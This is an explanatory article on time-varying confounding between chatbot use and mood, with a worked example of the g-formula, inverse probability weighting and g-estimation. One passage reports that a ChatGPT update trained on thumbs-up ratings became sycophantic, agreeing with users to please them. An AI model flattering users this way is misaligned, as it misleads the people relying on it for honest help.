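# Time-varying confounding between chatbot use and mood

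## How low mood and chatbot use drive each other

Time-varying confounding occurs when a factor that changes over time affects both what a person does next and how the person ends up, which makes it hard to work out cause and effect from records of people's behavior. In medicine, for example, a patient's current symptoms affect whether the doctor keeps prescribing a drug, and they also predict the patient's health a year later. The problem is much harder when earlier doses of the drug have also changed the symptoms. The epidemiologist James Robins published a general method for that harder case in 1986, but other researchers were slow to adopt it. *Time-Varying Confounding* (Cintron, Glymour and Matthay, 2021) cites a review that found two studies using or discussing such methods in 2000 and 112 in 2016.

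People often open a chatbot when they feel low. The conversation may change their mood, and their mood then affects whether they open it again.

Ruth, an imagined user, normally asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails. In the first week she quarrels with her sister, sleeps badly and ends the week low. So in the second week she starts talking to the chatbot at night, for about forty minutes at a time. Suppose this helps a little. But on Friday she learns that she will lose her job, and by Sunday she feels worse than a week earlier. In the third week she chats for ninety minutes a night and is still low at the end of it.

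In this story, the chatbot didn't harm Ruth, but a researcher who has only her usage and mood records could easily conclude that it did, because she chatted more as her mood got worse. The records would look the same if the chats had harmed her by keeping her up late and away from her friends. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a harmful loop of this kind in earlier research on AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. People turned to them out of loneliness, and continued use could deepen the loneliness.

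### What an effect of usage would be

To ask whether chatting helped Ruth is to compare two versions of the same three weeks. In one she chats every night of weeks two and three. In the other she does not chat at all. Her mood at the end of each version is a potential outcome, and the difference between the two is the causal effect for her. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook on the subject, point out that only one potential outcome ever happens, so researchers generally cannot find the effect for a single person. They aim for an average over many people instead. Write $Y^{a_1,a_2}$ for final mood when usage is $a_1$ in week two and $a_2$ in week three, with 1 for nightly chatting and 0 for none. The average effect of nightly chatting against none is then

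$$E[Y^{1,1}] - E[Y^{0,0}]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everybody in the population. This is an estimand, the exact causal quantity that a study tries to estimate. It is one of several, because two weeks with two options each allow four histories of usage and six pairs to compare. Chatting only in week two might do something quite different from chatting only in week three.

The treatment also has to be clearly defined. Epidemiologists use "treatment" or "exposure" for whatever they study the effect of, even if nobody prescribed it. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives "weight loss" as a bad example, since exercise and cancer both produce it. "Using a chatbot" has the same weakness, since someone could spend forty minutes writing cover letters or confiding in a simulated boyfriend. Usage therefore has to cover amount, frequency and purpose, and a study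 has to specify which of these it means.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Confounding is the main obstacle to simply comparing heavy chatbot users with light users. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Ruth's quarrel is a confounder if it makes her chat more and also leaves her sad two weeks later. Chatting and sadness then go together even if chatting has no effect on mood. The usual remedy is to adjust for the quarrel by comparing heavy and light users who had the same sort of quarrel. Regression does roughly this for many factors at once.

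A mediator lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. If late-night chatting makes Ruth lose sleep and the lost sleep makes her sad, then sleep is a mediator. Adjusting for sleep is a mistake when estimating the whole effect of chatting, because comparing people who slept equally well leaves out any harm that chatting causes through sleep.

A collider is a common effect of two other things. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank will each keep a car from starting, and across all cars the two are unrelated. But among cars that won't start, one with a full tank probably has a flat battery. Looking only at cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes that doesn't exist across all cases.

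Another problem is reverse causation, where the supposed outcome (mood) drives the treatment (chatbot use). Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people at one point in time and found more depressive symptoms among daily AI users. They wrote that the result was equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) offers a similar pair of explanations for its finding that people who use chatbots intensely for companionship tend to have lower well-being.

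If researchers measure mood repeatedly, they can adjust for how low people felt before they chatted. This can work well for a single burst of chatting, but it causes problems when the chatting goes on week after week.

### The causal graph

Researchers draw such problems as a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and each arrow means that one variable affects another. Ruth's graph has five points:

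- **Usage 1** is her chatting in week two.
- **Mood 1** is her mood at the end of week two.
- **Usage 2** is her chatting in week three.
- **Final mood** is her mood at the end of week three.
- **Job loss** is a cause that the researcher never recorded.

Usage 1 has arrows to mood 1, usage 2 (because of habit) and final mood. Mood 1 has arrows to usage 2 and final mood. Usage 2 has an arrow to final mood. The job loss has arrows to mood 1 and final mood. Ruth's low mood in week one comes before all of these, and for simplicity we can assume that the researcher recorded it and compares only people who started out equally low.

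Causal graphs of this type may not contain loops. This graph can still show mood and chatbot use affecting each other because it divides time into steps. As Hernán and Robins explain, each variable then affects only later values of the other.

Mood 1 is hard to handle because it plays three roles. It is a confounder for usage 2, since it affects both usage 2 and final mood. It is a mediator for usage 1, since the early chats affect final mood partly through it. It is also a collider, since usage 1 and the job loss both affect it. This situation, in which earlier treatment changes a time-varying confounder, is called treatment-confounder feedback. Not every time-varying confounder is affected by earlier treatment. A student's exam timetable changes from week to week and affects both chatting and mood, but chatting does not change the timetable, so ordinary adjustment for exam weeks is fine.

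The arrow from mood to usage is fairly well supported. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, and about two-thirds of those did so at least monthly. A year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, also found some evidence that feeling disconnected from others predicts more social use later. The arrow from earlier to later usage has support too. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Among the 439 who answered both times, people who were one standard deviation above average in intensity of use at the start were about 0.43 standard deviations above average at the end, other things equal.

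The effect of usage on mood is less certain than the effect of mood on usage. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotional state. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot because they are sad. If usage had no effect on mood and no unmeasured factor affected both, there would be no feedback, and ordinary adjustment for mood would be enough. But researchers can hardly assume this when their study is meant to test whether usage affects mood.

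### The double bind

In *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies*, Wood, Lapane and colleagues (2017) use antidepressants to illustrate a double bind for analysts. Taking the drug earlier in pregnancy affects depressive symptoms later, and those symptoms affect who keeps taking it. An analyst who controls for depression severity is therefore controlling for something the drug has already changed.

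Suppose the researcher leaves mood 1 out of the analysis of Ruth and people like her. A disproportionate number of the people who used the chatbot heavily in week three had ended week two feeling low, and many of them would have ended week three feeling low however much they used it. Usage 2 would therefore look more harmful than it is, and it would appear to lower mood even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

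So the researcher adjusts for mood 1, comparing only people who felt equally low at the end of week two. This corrects the estimate for usage 2 but distorts the estimate for usage 1 in two ways. Cintron and colleagues describe both for a similar graph about housing subsidies and children's cognition.

The simpler fault is that comparing Ruth only with people who felt the same as she did on that Sunday leaves out part of the effect of chatting. If the week-two chats lifted her mood and some of the lift lasted, the comparison discards that lasting lift.

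The other fault comes from the collider. Among people who felt equally low that Sunday, some had chatted all week and some had not. If chatting helps, those who chatted and still felt that low probably had something else go wrong, such as losing a job, and that trouble also lowers their final mood. Within this group, early chatting is therefore associated with a worse final mood that it did not cause. If chatting instead makes people feel worse, those who did not chat are the ones who probably had some other trouble, so early chatting looks protective. In simple cases like this one, the bias runs opposite to the effect of chatting on mood 1, so it can make a real benefit look like harm, or the reverse.

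No single ordinary regression solves this problem. A regression that adjusts for usage 1 and mood 1 can correctly estimate the effect of usage 2. A separate regression that omits mood 1 and usage 2 can correctly estimate the effect of usage 1, including the effect of any later chatting it causes. But the estimand is the effect of both weeks together, and adding the two estimates counts that later chatting twice.

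A larger sample doesn't help either, because it shrinks only random error, and this error is systematic. With ten million people like Ruth, the researcher would get the same wrong number with a narrower margin around it. Measuring mood more often doesn't solve the problem, since each extra week adds another mood score that is both a result of past usage and a cause of future usage. Hernán and Robins warn that this increases the chance of a large bias, and they show with invented data that a treatment with no effect can look harmful both before and after adjustment. Matching people on mood fails for the same reason as regression. Robins's g-methods use the same records but adjust for mood one step at a time, so they can correct for its influence on the next week's usage without blocking the effect of the previous week's usage.

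G-methods still depend on sequential exchangeability, an assumption that nobody can check from the data. It holds that, given the recorded history, each decision about usage is unrelated to what the outcomes would have been under different usage. In Ruth's graph, the job loss affects her chatting only through her recorded mood. But real unemployment also brings free evenings and a CV to write, which could affect her chatting directly. If the graph had an arrow from the job loss straight to usage 2, the assumption would fail, and adjusting for mood would no longer be enough, whether by g-methods or any other means.

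### How much people chat, and what the chatbot replies

So far the treatment has been Ruth's usage, which she chooses. A chatbot's developer often wants to know instead how the chatbot's replies, which the developer's model generates, affect her. People often treat these two questions as one, under a heading like "the effect of AI on mental health", but the questions require different evidence.

Ruth's reasons for chatting until midnight come mostly from parts of her life that researchers can't observe. The reasons for a chatbot's reply are easier to recover, because the model produces it from text and settings that the developer can record. But the same loop can still arise, because a model may reply more gently to someone who sounds distressed, and the reply may then affect how distressed that person is in the next conversation.

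Experiments can also separate the effect of mood on use from the effect of use on mood. Zhao and colleagues randomised access to AI, which changed usage. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned a kind of chatbot and conversation but had some choice over how long they talked. Random assignment protects the comparison between kinds of chatbot from confounding, but comparing the trial's heavy and light users is as open to confounding as the same comparison in a survey.

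Good evidence that heavy use worsens mood might justify a developer adding a reminder to take a break, but it would not settle whether the chatbot's replies should be warmer or cooler. The amount of use and the warmth of replies can also affect each other. If warmer replies keep people chatting for longer, usage mediates the effect of warmth on mood.

### Scoring mood, and training on the score

Perlis and colleagues measured mood with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 patients. Respondents rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Among 580 patients whom a mental health professional also interviewed, 88%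 of those with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10.

The PHQ-9 is a decent measure of depressive symptoms, but it covers the past two weeks, which is too long to show clearly how mood and chatbot use affect each other every few days. Ruth's score at the end of week two would also cover week one, before her late-night chats began. A researcher who treated that score as her mood after the chats would be mixing up the order of cause and effect.

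Some developers might want to use mood measurements to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a number called a reward signal scores the model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI built one such signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. It later concluded that this and other changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please.

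A thumbs-up records a user's approval in the moment. Ruth may well give one at midnight to a chatbot that agrees her sister is awful, and be no happier the following week. Time spent is arguably a worse measure, since a miserable person who can't stop chatting would score highly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT when it helps and leave it alone when it doesn't. Developers have also tried rewarding good conduct more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure how the model behaves, so they don't show how its users feel a month later.

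A reward based on later mood would train the model directly to improve users' mood, for instance by giving a higher reward when a user has a low PHQ-9 score a month after a conversation. But sad people may get more gentle replies with helpline numbers, and they also tend to have worse scores a month later. Training on the raw scores could therefore teach the model to avoid gentle replies, even if those replies had helped everyone who received them.

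## A worked example: two weeks of chatbot use analysed four ways

This section compares the methods on invented data, for which the right answer is known. In the dataset, 1,000 people use a chatbot for two weeks, and each person's use in a given week is either heavy or light. In week 1, 500 people use it heavily and 500 lightly, for reasons unrelated to mood. At the end of that week, 40% of the heavy users and 60% of the light users are in low mood, so heavy use has helped. In week 2, 80% of the people in low mood use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else.

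At the end of week 2 everyone fills in a depression questionnaire on which higher scores are worse. The score is 8 points, plus 8 if the person was in low mood after week 1, minus 1 if the person used the chatbot heavily in week 2. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for use in the two weeks (1 for heavy, 0 for light), $L$ for mood after week 1 (1 for low, 0 otherwise) and $Y$ for the final score. Then

$$Y = 8 + 8L - A_2$$

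Week 1 use is not in this formula, but it still affects the score because it changes how many people end that week in low mood. The example leaves out random variation to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Week 1 use | Mood after week 1 | Week 2 use | People | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Low | Heavy | 160 | 15 |
| Heavy | Low | Light | 40 | 16 |
| Heavy | Not low | Heavy | 60 | 7 |
| Heavy | Not low | Light | 240 | 8 |
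| Light | Low | Heavy | 240 | 15 |
| Light | Low | Light | 60 | 16 |
| Light | Not low | Heavy | 40 | 7 |
| Light | Not low | Light | 160 | 8 |

The estimand is the effect of heavy use in both weeks compared with light use in both weeks. If all 1,000 people had used the chatbot heavily throughout, 40% would have been in low mood after week 1 and scored 15, and the other 60% would have scored 7. The average is 10.2. If all of them had used it lightly throughout, 60% would have scored 16 and 40% would have scored 8, for an average of 12.8. Heavy use therefore lowers the average score by 2.6 points.

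### The raw and mood-adjusted comparisons

A researcher who has only the table might start by comparing the 220 people who used the chatbot heavily in both weeks with the 220 who used it lightly in both. The heavy users average 12.82 and the light users 10.18, so heavy use appears to do 2.64 points of harm, almost exactly the reverse of its true effect. This happens because 160 of the heavy users were in low mood after week 1, compared with 60 of the light users. People who felt better after the first week mostly cut back, so they were no longer in the heavy-use group.

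Adjusting for mood correctly shows that chatbot use helps, but it underestimates the benefit. Among people in low mood, heavy users in both weeks score 15 and light users in both weeks score 16. Among everyone else, the scores are 7 and 8. The estimated benefit is therefore 1 point in both groups. A regression of the final score on $A_1$, $A_2$ and $L$ gives the same estimate, with a coefficient of 0 for week 1 use. But heavy use in week 1 keeps a fifth of users out of low mood, which lowers each of their scores by 8 points. Adjusting for mood removes this benefit, which averages 1.6 points across all heavy users in week 1.

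### The g-formula

The g-formula averages the final scores over the moods that each plan would produce. For two weeks, it is

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid A_1=a_1, L=l, A_2=a_2]\; P(L=l \mid A_1=a_1)$$

The first term is the average score of people who followed the plan and had mood $l$ after week 1. The second is the share of people who had that mood after using the chatbot in week 1 as the plan requires. The researcher can read both from the table:

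$$E[Y^{1,1}] = 15 \times 0.4 + 7 \times 0.6 = 10.2$$

$$E[Y^{0,0}] = 16 \times 0.6 + 8 \times 0.4 = 12.8$$

The difference is −2.6, as it should be. The 0.4 and 0.6 come from all 500 people who started with heavy use and all 500 who started with light use, including those who switched in week 2. Ordinary adjustment in effect gives both plans the same mix of moods. Half of all 1,000 people were in low mood, and applying that proportion to both plans gives averages of 11 and 12, the same 1-point benefit as before.

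The same formula gives 11.2 for heavy use followed by light use, and 11.8 for light followed by heavy. So if people could manage only one week of heavy use, the first week would be the better choice.

With ten weeks and a dozen recorded factors, most histories would occur once or never, so researchers couldn't read the averages from a table. They would instead use the parametric g-formula, which simulates outcomes from regression models fitted for each factor and for the outcome. *gfoRmula* (McGrath, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a software package that does this in two steps. The package first estimates how each factor depends on what came before. It then simulates a large group of people week by week, setting their use to whatever the plan requires, and averages their outcomes.

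### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting changes how much each person counts and leaves the scores as they are. Of the 300 people who were not in low mood after a week of heavy use, only 60 used the chatbot heavily again in week 2. Those 60 have to represent all 300. Each had a 20% chance of heavy use that week, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 160 who were in low mood and kept using it heavily had an 80% chance, so each gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

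The weighted group then contains 60 × 5 = 300 people who were not in low mood and 160 × 1.25 = 200 who were. That is the original group of 500 heavy users, with its original mix of moods, and its average score is

$$\frac{200 \times 15 + 300 \times 7}{500} = 10.2$$

For light use, the 60 people in low mood get a weight of 5 and the 160 others get a weight of 1.25. These weights recreate the original group of 500 light users, whose average is 12.8.

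In full, the method rests on this equation:

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = E\left[\frac{I(A_1=a_1, A_2=a_2)\; Y}{P(A_1=a_1)\; P(A_2=a_2 \mid A_1=a_1, L)}\right]$$

Here $I$ is 1 for people who followed the plan and 0 for everyone else. The full weight also includes a factor of one over the probability of week 1 use, but that factor is 2 for everyone, so it cancels when we divide each group's weighted total by its total weight.

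After weighting, mood no longer predicts week 2 use, so an analyst can fit a simple model to the weighted data without including mood at all. This is a marginal structural model, and for the example it comes out as

$$E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] = 12.8 - 1.6a_1 - 1.0a_2$$

Researchers often use stabilised weights, which vary less, and similar weights can correct for people who drop out of a study.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. On each side of the comparison, 60 of the 220 people have 300 of the 500 units of weight. In real data, people with the same history have different scores, and a few unusual scores among those 60 could change the result a lot. If one person with a weight of 5 scored 27 instead of 7, the weighted average would rise by 0.2 points. The same change in someone with a weight of 1.25 would raise it by 0.05. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample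 size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 500²/1,750, or about 143, so the 220 weighted people are roughly as informative as 143 people with equal weights.

Real studies can lose much more of their effective sample size. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026), a study of blood tests ordered alongside tests for respiratory viruses, 4,608 records for one blood test had an effective sample size of 1,363, and the largest weight was about 36. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights to limit this loss, but capping brings back some of the bias. For that blood test, it lowered the estimated share of abnormal results from 11.06% to 8.61%. In the invented example, capping the weights at 2.5 would turn the benefit of 2.6 points into an apparent harm of 0.14 points.

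### G-estimation

G-estimation starts with the last decision and works backwards, as Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, would in this example. For each week, G-estimation estimates a blip, here the effect of heavy rather than light use that week, given the person's history so far and light use afterwards.

One group of people used the chatbot heavily in week 1 and were then in low mood. The researcher guesses a value for the week 2 blip and subtracts it from the score of those in the group who used the chatbot heavily in week 2. If the guess is right, this gives the score they would have had with light use, which should match the score of those in the group who did use it lightly. The heavy users scored 15 and the light users 16, so 15 minus the blip must equal 16, and the blip is −1. The other three histories also give −1.

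If the blip is the same for every history, one formula finds it without any guessing:

$$\hat\psi_2 = \frac{\sum Y\,(A_2 - p)}{\sum A_2\,(A_2 - p)} = \frac{-160}{160} = -1$$

In this formula $p$ is each person's probability of heavy use in week 2 given their history, either 0.8 or 0.2, and the sums run over all 1,000 people.

Next, the researcher removes the week 2 effect by adding 1 point to the score of everyone who used the chatbot heavily that week. Everyone who was in low mood then has an adjusted score of 16, and everyone else has 8. The average is 11.2 among people who used the chatbot heavily in week 1 and 12.8 among those who used it lightly. The week 1 blip is therefore −1.6, and the two blips add up to −2.6. Simple addition works because the week 2 blip is the same for everyone. If it varied, the researcher would have to average it over the histories that heavy use in week 1 produces.

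G-estimation is most useful when the blip varies. For example, chatting might help people who feel low and do nothing for people who feel fine. A standard marginal structural model would give only an average of those two effects, while the structural nested model used in g-estimation can estimate each one.

### When heavy use does harm

In a mirror version of the data, heavy use worsens mood. 60% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users go on to have low mood, and heavy use in week 2 adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1. People in low mood still tend to use the chatbot heavily in week 2. The average is 13.8 with heavy use in both weeks and 11.2 with light use in both, so the true harm is 2.6 points.

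The raw comparison gives a harm of 6.71 points, and adjusting for mood gives a harm of 1. Both have the right sign this time. Low mood leads to heavy use in both versions, so the raw comparison is biased towards harm in both. That bias hides a real benefit in the first version and exaggerates a real harm in the second. A researcher who sees a raw harm therefore can't tell from its sign alone whether the chatbot helps or harms. The three g-methods give 2.6 here too.

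Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2016), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, use a similar example to teach the methods to epidemiologists. They invented data on a million people with HIV who were or were not treated at each of two times. The outcome was a count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the recorded confounder was the amount of virus in the blood just before the second treatment. The true effect of being treated both times was 50 cells per cubic millimetre. Ordinary regression gave 60.9 without the confounder and 42.6 with it, while all three g-methods gave 50. An ordinary regression that included only the second treatment and the confounder correctly estimated the effect of the second treatment alone, which was 25.

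### Why the g-formula works

The g-formula turns a question about plans that most people didn't follow into a calculation on recorded data. It takes four steps to get from one to the other, and most of them need an assumption:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y^{a_1,a_2}] &= E[Y^{a_1,a_2} \mid A_1=a_1] \\
&= \sum_l E[Y^{a_1,a_2} \mid A_1=a_1, L=l]\,P(L=l \mid A_1=a_1) \\
&= \sum_l E[Y^{a_1,a_2} \mid A_1=a_1, L=l, A_2=a_2]\,P(L=l \mid A_1=a_1) \\
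&= \sum_l E[Y \mid A_1=a_1, L=l, A_2=a_2]\,P(L=l \mid A_1=a_1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line requires week 1 use to be unrelated to the potential outcomes. The second only splits people by mood. The third requires week 2 use to be unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same week 1 use and the same mood. The assumptions behind the first and third lines together make up sequential exchangeability. The last line replaces potential outcomes with recorded scores, which requires consistency. Positivity ensures that every group whose average the formula uses has people in it. Weighting and g-estimation need the same assumptions, although g-estimation can sometimes do without positivity if its model of the blip is right.

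### Consistency

Consistency means that a person who used the chatbot heavily in both weeks has the score they would have had under the plan "heavy use in both weeks". This fails if "heavy use" covers several different kinds of use. Hernán and Robins describe two imaginary trials of the same operation, with the same protocol and similar patients. In one, the highest-risk patients get the most experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk, and many patients die. The protocol didn't specify which surgeons should operate on which patients, so "having the operation" meant something different in each trial.

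Chatbots have a similar problem because operators often replace the underlying model. If an operator releases a warmer model between weeks 1 and 2, heavy use in the second week is a different treatment from heavy use in the first, and the estimate may not apply to later models. Researchers have to use what they know about the subject to decide which differences matter, because they can't determine this from the data. They can leave out details that probably make little difference to mood, such as whether someone types on a phone or a laptop.

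The notation also assumes that one person's use doesn't affect another person's outcome. This assumption could fail among school friends. A teenager who never opens a companion app might still get lonelier if all her friends spend their evenings on one.

### Sequential exchangeability

The example satisfies sequential exchangeability by construction. A real study has to measure enough to make the assumption believable, and often it doesn't even measure mood partway through. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, and examined whether changes in outcomes such as sleep and life satisfaction were associated with how much people used it. But users answered the questions only at the start and in week 4, so the study can't show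 whether a bad second week led to heavier use in the third. Without the mood column, the g-formula for the invented data would have nothing to average over and would return the raw comparison, an apparent harm of 2.64 points.

Even when a study records mood, it may miss other causes. Suppose half of the 1,000 people get bad news during week 1, unrelated to their chatbot use, and nobody records it. Bad news adds 6 points to the final score and makes low mood more common. Among heavy users, 60% of those with bad news and 20% of the rest have low mood after week 1. Among light users, the figures are 80% and 40%. The overall rates of low mood are still 40% for heavy users and 60% for light users, and the true benefit of heavy use is still 2.6 points.

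The mood-adjusted comparison now gets worse, because mood is a collider. Among people in low mood, 75% of heavy users had bad news, against 67% of light users. Among everyone else, the shares are 33% and 25%. Heavy users had bad news more often in both groups, and the apparent benefit shrinks from 1 point to 0.5.

The g-methods still give 2.6. Averaging over mood recombines the two groups of heavy users in their original proportions, so exactly half of them had bad news, and it does the same for the light users. The diagram that Naimi and colleagues used to build their data also has an unmeasured cause of this kind. Hernán and Robins invented data with such a cause, in which a treatment with no effect looks harmful, and all three g-methods correctly give zero.

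But as with Ruth's job loss, this works only if bad news affects chatbot use solely through recorded mood. Suppose instead that people with bad news chat more than others in the same mood. Among people in low mood, 90% of those with bad news and 60% of those without it now use the chatbot heavily in week 2. Among people not in low mood, the figures are 40% and 10%. The table gives the estimated effect of heavy use in both situations, with a minus sign for a benefit.

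| | Bad news affects use only through mood | Bad news also affects use directly |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Raw comparison | +4.27 | +6.07 |
| Adjusted for mood | −0.5 | +1.91 |
| All three g-methods | −2.6 | +0.13 |

In the second situation, the g-methods estimate a slight harm when the true effect is a substantial benefit. Their estimates are still more accurate than the alternatives, but a researcher would probably conclude that the chatbot did nothing. The agreement of all three g-methods doesn't show that the estimate is right, because in a table this simple the g-formula and weighting always produce the same number.

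*Instrumental variable approaches for estimating time-varying treatment effects in comparative effectiveness research* (2025) says that researchers often can't plausibly assume they have measured all the confounders, even with medical records, where data on important factors may be incomplete or missing. The assumption is probably even less plausible in chatbot studies. If someone turns to a chatbot because of a terrible day on Wednesday but has recovered by Sunday, a weekly questionnaire can miss the bad day.

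### Positivity

Positivity requires that people had some chance of each option, whatever their relevant history. In the example they all did, since even the less likely choice had a 20% chance. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes two ways the requirement can fail.

Random non-positivity means that an option was possible but nobody in the data took it. The paper's example is a study of whether going to religious services every week makes people give more to charity. If few people start going weekly in a given year, even a large survey may include too few of them to learn from. The same could happen in a study of light chatbot users who become heavy users.

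Near-violations of positivity are a problem too. Suppose that in week 2, 98% of people in low mood and only 2% of the others used the chatbot heavily. Then only 6 people, each with a weight of 50, would represent the 300 who used it heavily in week 1 and were not in low mood. The 202 people who used it heavily in both weeks would have an effective sample size of about 16. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (2025) studies this problem with simulated patients, some of whom always get treatment when they are in poor health, so untreated patients in poor health are very rare.

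Deterministic non-positivity means that an option was never available. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025) gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which guidelines rule out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. A chatbot operator might similarly end the conversation and show a helpline number whenever someone seems to be in crisis. Nobody in crisis could then be a heavy user, even in a larger dataset. The researcher would have to ask about a different plan, such as heavy use except during a crisis.

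Software may not warn you when positivity fails. Hernán and Robins explain that a weighted comparison still produces a number, but it is a comparison between two different groups of people and has no causal meaning.

### Correct modelling

The invented example needs no statistical models because it has only eight kinds of history. Real studies have far more, and each g-method then depends on different models. The parametric g-formula needs good models of the outcome and of every time-varying confounder. Weighting needs a good model of who uses the chatbot heavily. G-estimation needs that model and a good model of the blip. Chatbot use is awkward to model because a few people use chatbots far more than everyone else. If the model assumes that each extra hour has the same effect, someone who chats for eight hours a day can strongly influence the estimate for people who chat for twenty minutes.

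The usual check on a parametric g-formula is to simulate the data without changing anyone's behaviour and compare the result with what really happened. In *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 studies and found that 63 had made some form of this check, all of them for at least the outcome. Only 25 had reported it for all variables at all time points. To find out whether checking only some variables matters, the researchers tried 20 sets of models on records of 9,288 car workers. Seventeen sets reproduced deaths from heart disease well, but some of those were clearly wrong about other variables. Similarly, the models in a chatbot study could match the average depression score every week but badly mispredict who keeps chatting. The study's estimate of what would happen under a different pattern of use could then be wrong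 despite the match.

Hernán and Robins recommend using both the g-formula and weighting. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models must be wrong. Similar answers don't prove that the models are right, because both could be wrong in the same direction. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches and give the right answer in large samples if either the models of treatment or the models of the outcome are correct. None of these checks can detect an unrecorded cause such as the bad news.

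### A real study with two periods

Luo, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, analysed real data with nearly the same structure as the example. They studied 298 adults in Japan, most with mild depressive symptoms, who were given an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The app had no chatbot. It taught people to plan enjoyable activities, with seven lessons and with worksheets they could fill in as often as they liked. A trial assigned people to the app, but they decided how much to use it. Luo and colleagues point out that people might use it more because their symptoms persisted, or because a quick improvement motivated them.

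They split the first six weeks in half and classed each person's use in each half as "few" or "many". They then used the parametric g-formula to adjust for PHQ-9 score, life difficulties and motivation at week 3. People who did many lessons early and few later had PHQ-9 scores 1.47 points lower at week 6 than people who did few in both halves (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.52). At week 26 the difference was 1.27 points (0.17 to 2.53). Doing many worksheets in both halves lowered scores by 1.25 points at week 6, but the benefit did not last to week 26.

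Luo and colleagues conclude that doing lessons early brings a lasting benefit even if people do fewer later. But the way they defined the groups weakens this conclusion. "Many" lessons meant at least four in the first half and at least three in the second. As there were only seven lessons, people could do many in both halves only by completing exactly four and then three. Someone who finished five in the first three weeks had only two left, and was put in the same group as people who lost interest. This makes the consistency assumption less plausible, because "many, then few" covers two very different kinds of behaviour. It also makes the positivity assumption less plausible, because the fastest learners could not do many lessons in the second half. The worksheet results don't have this problem, because there was no upper limit on worksheets.

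## Zidovudine and HIV: how marginal structural models reversed an estimate

Robins's work on treatment-confounder feedback began with questions about factory workers' health. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that he trained as a doctor, co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases. In those cases he regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had probably caused someone's illness or death. Most biostatisticians at the time insisted that only randomised trials could show causation, but it would be unethical to run a trial that exposed workers to a poison such as arsenic.

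Factory records can make a poisonous dust look harmless because workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. The workers with thirty years of exposure are therefore the ones who stayed healthy enough to work that long. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker survivor effect.

Adjusting for whether someone still works at the factory doesn't solve this if the dust is one of the reasons people leave. Employment is then both a result of past exposure and a cause of future exposure, as mood is for Ruth's chatting. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, showed that standard analyses can underestimate the harm with or without this adjustment. He reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers with his own method and found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, two effects that the standard methods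 had missed.

In *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers*, Keil and Richardson (2016) applied the g-formula to data on 8,014 men from a smelter in Montana. Men with more recent exposure were much more likely to leave work, so simple adjustment for employment would have failed. They estimated that 22 fewer men in every 1,000 would have died by age 70 if the smelter had exposed nobody to arsenic (95% confidence interval 10 to 35). But every worker was exposed, so this estimate depends on the models correctly predicting deaths without exposure.

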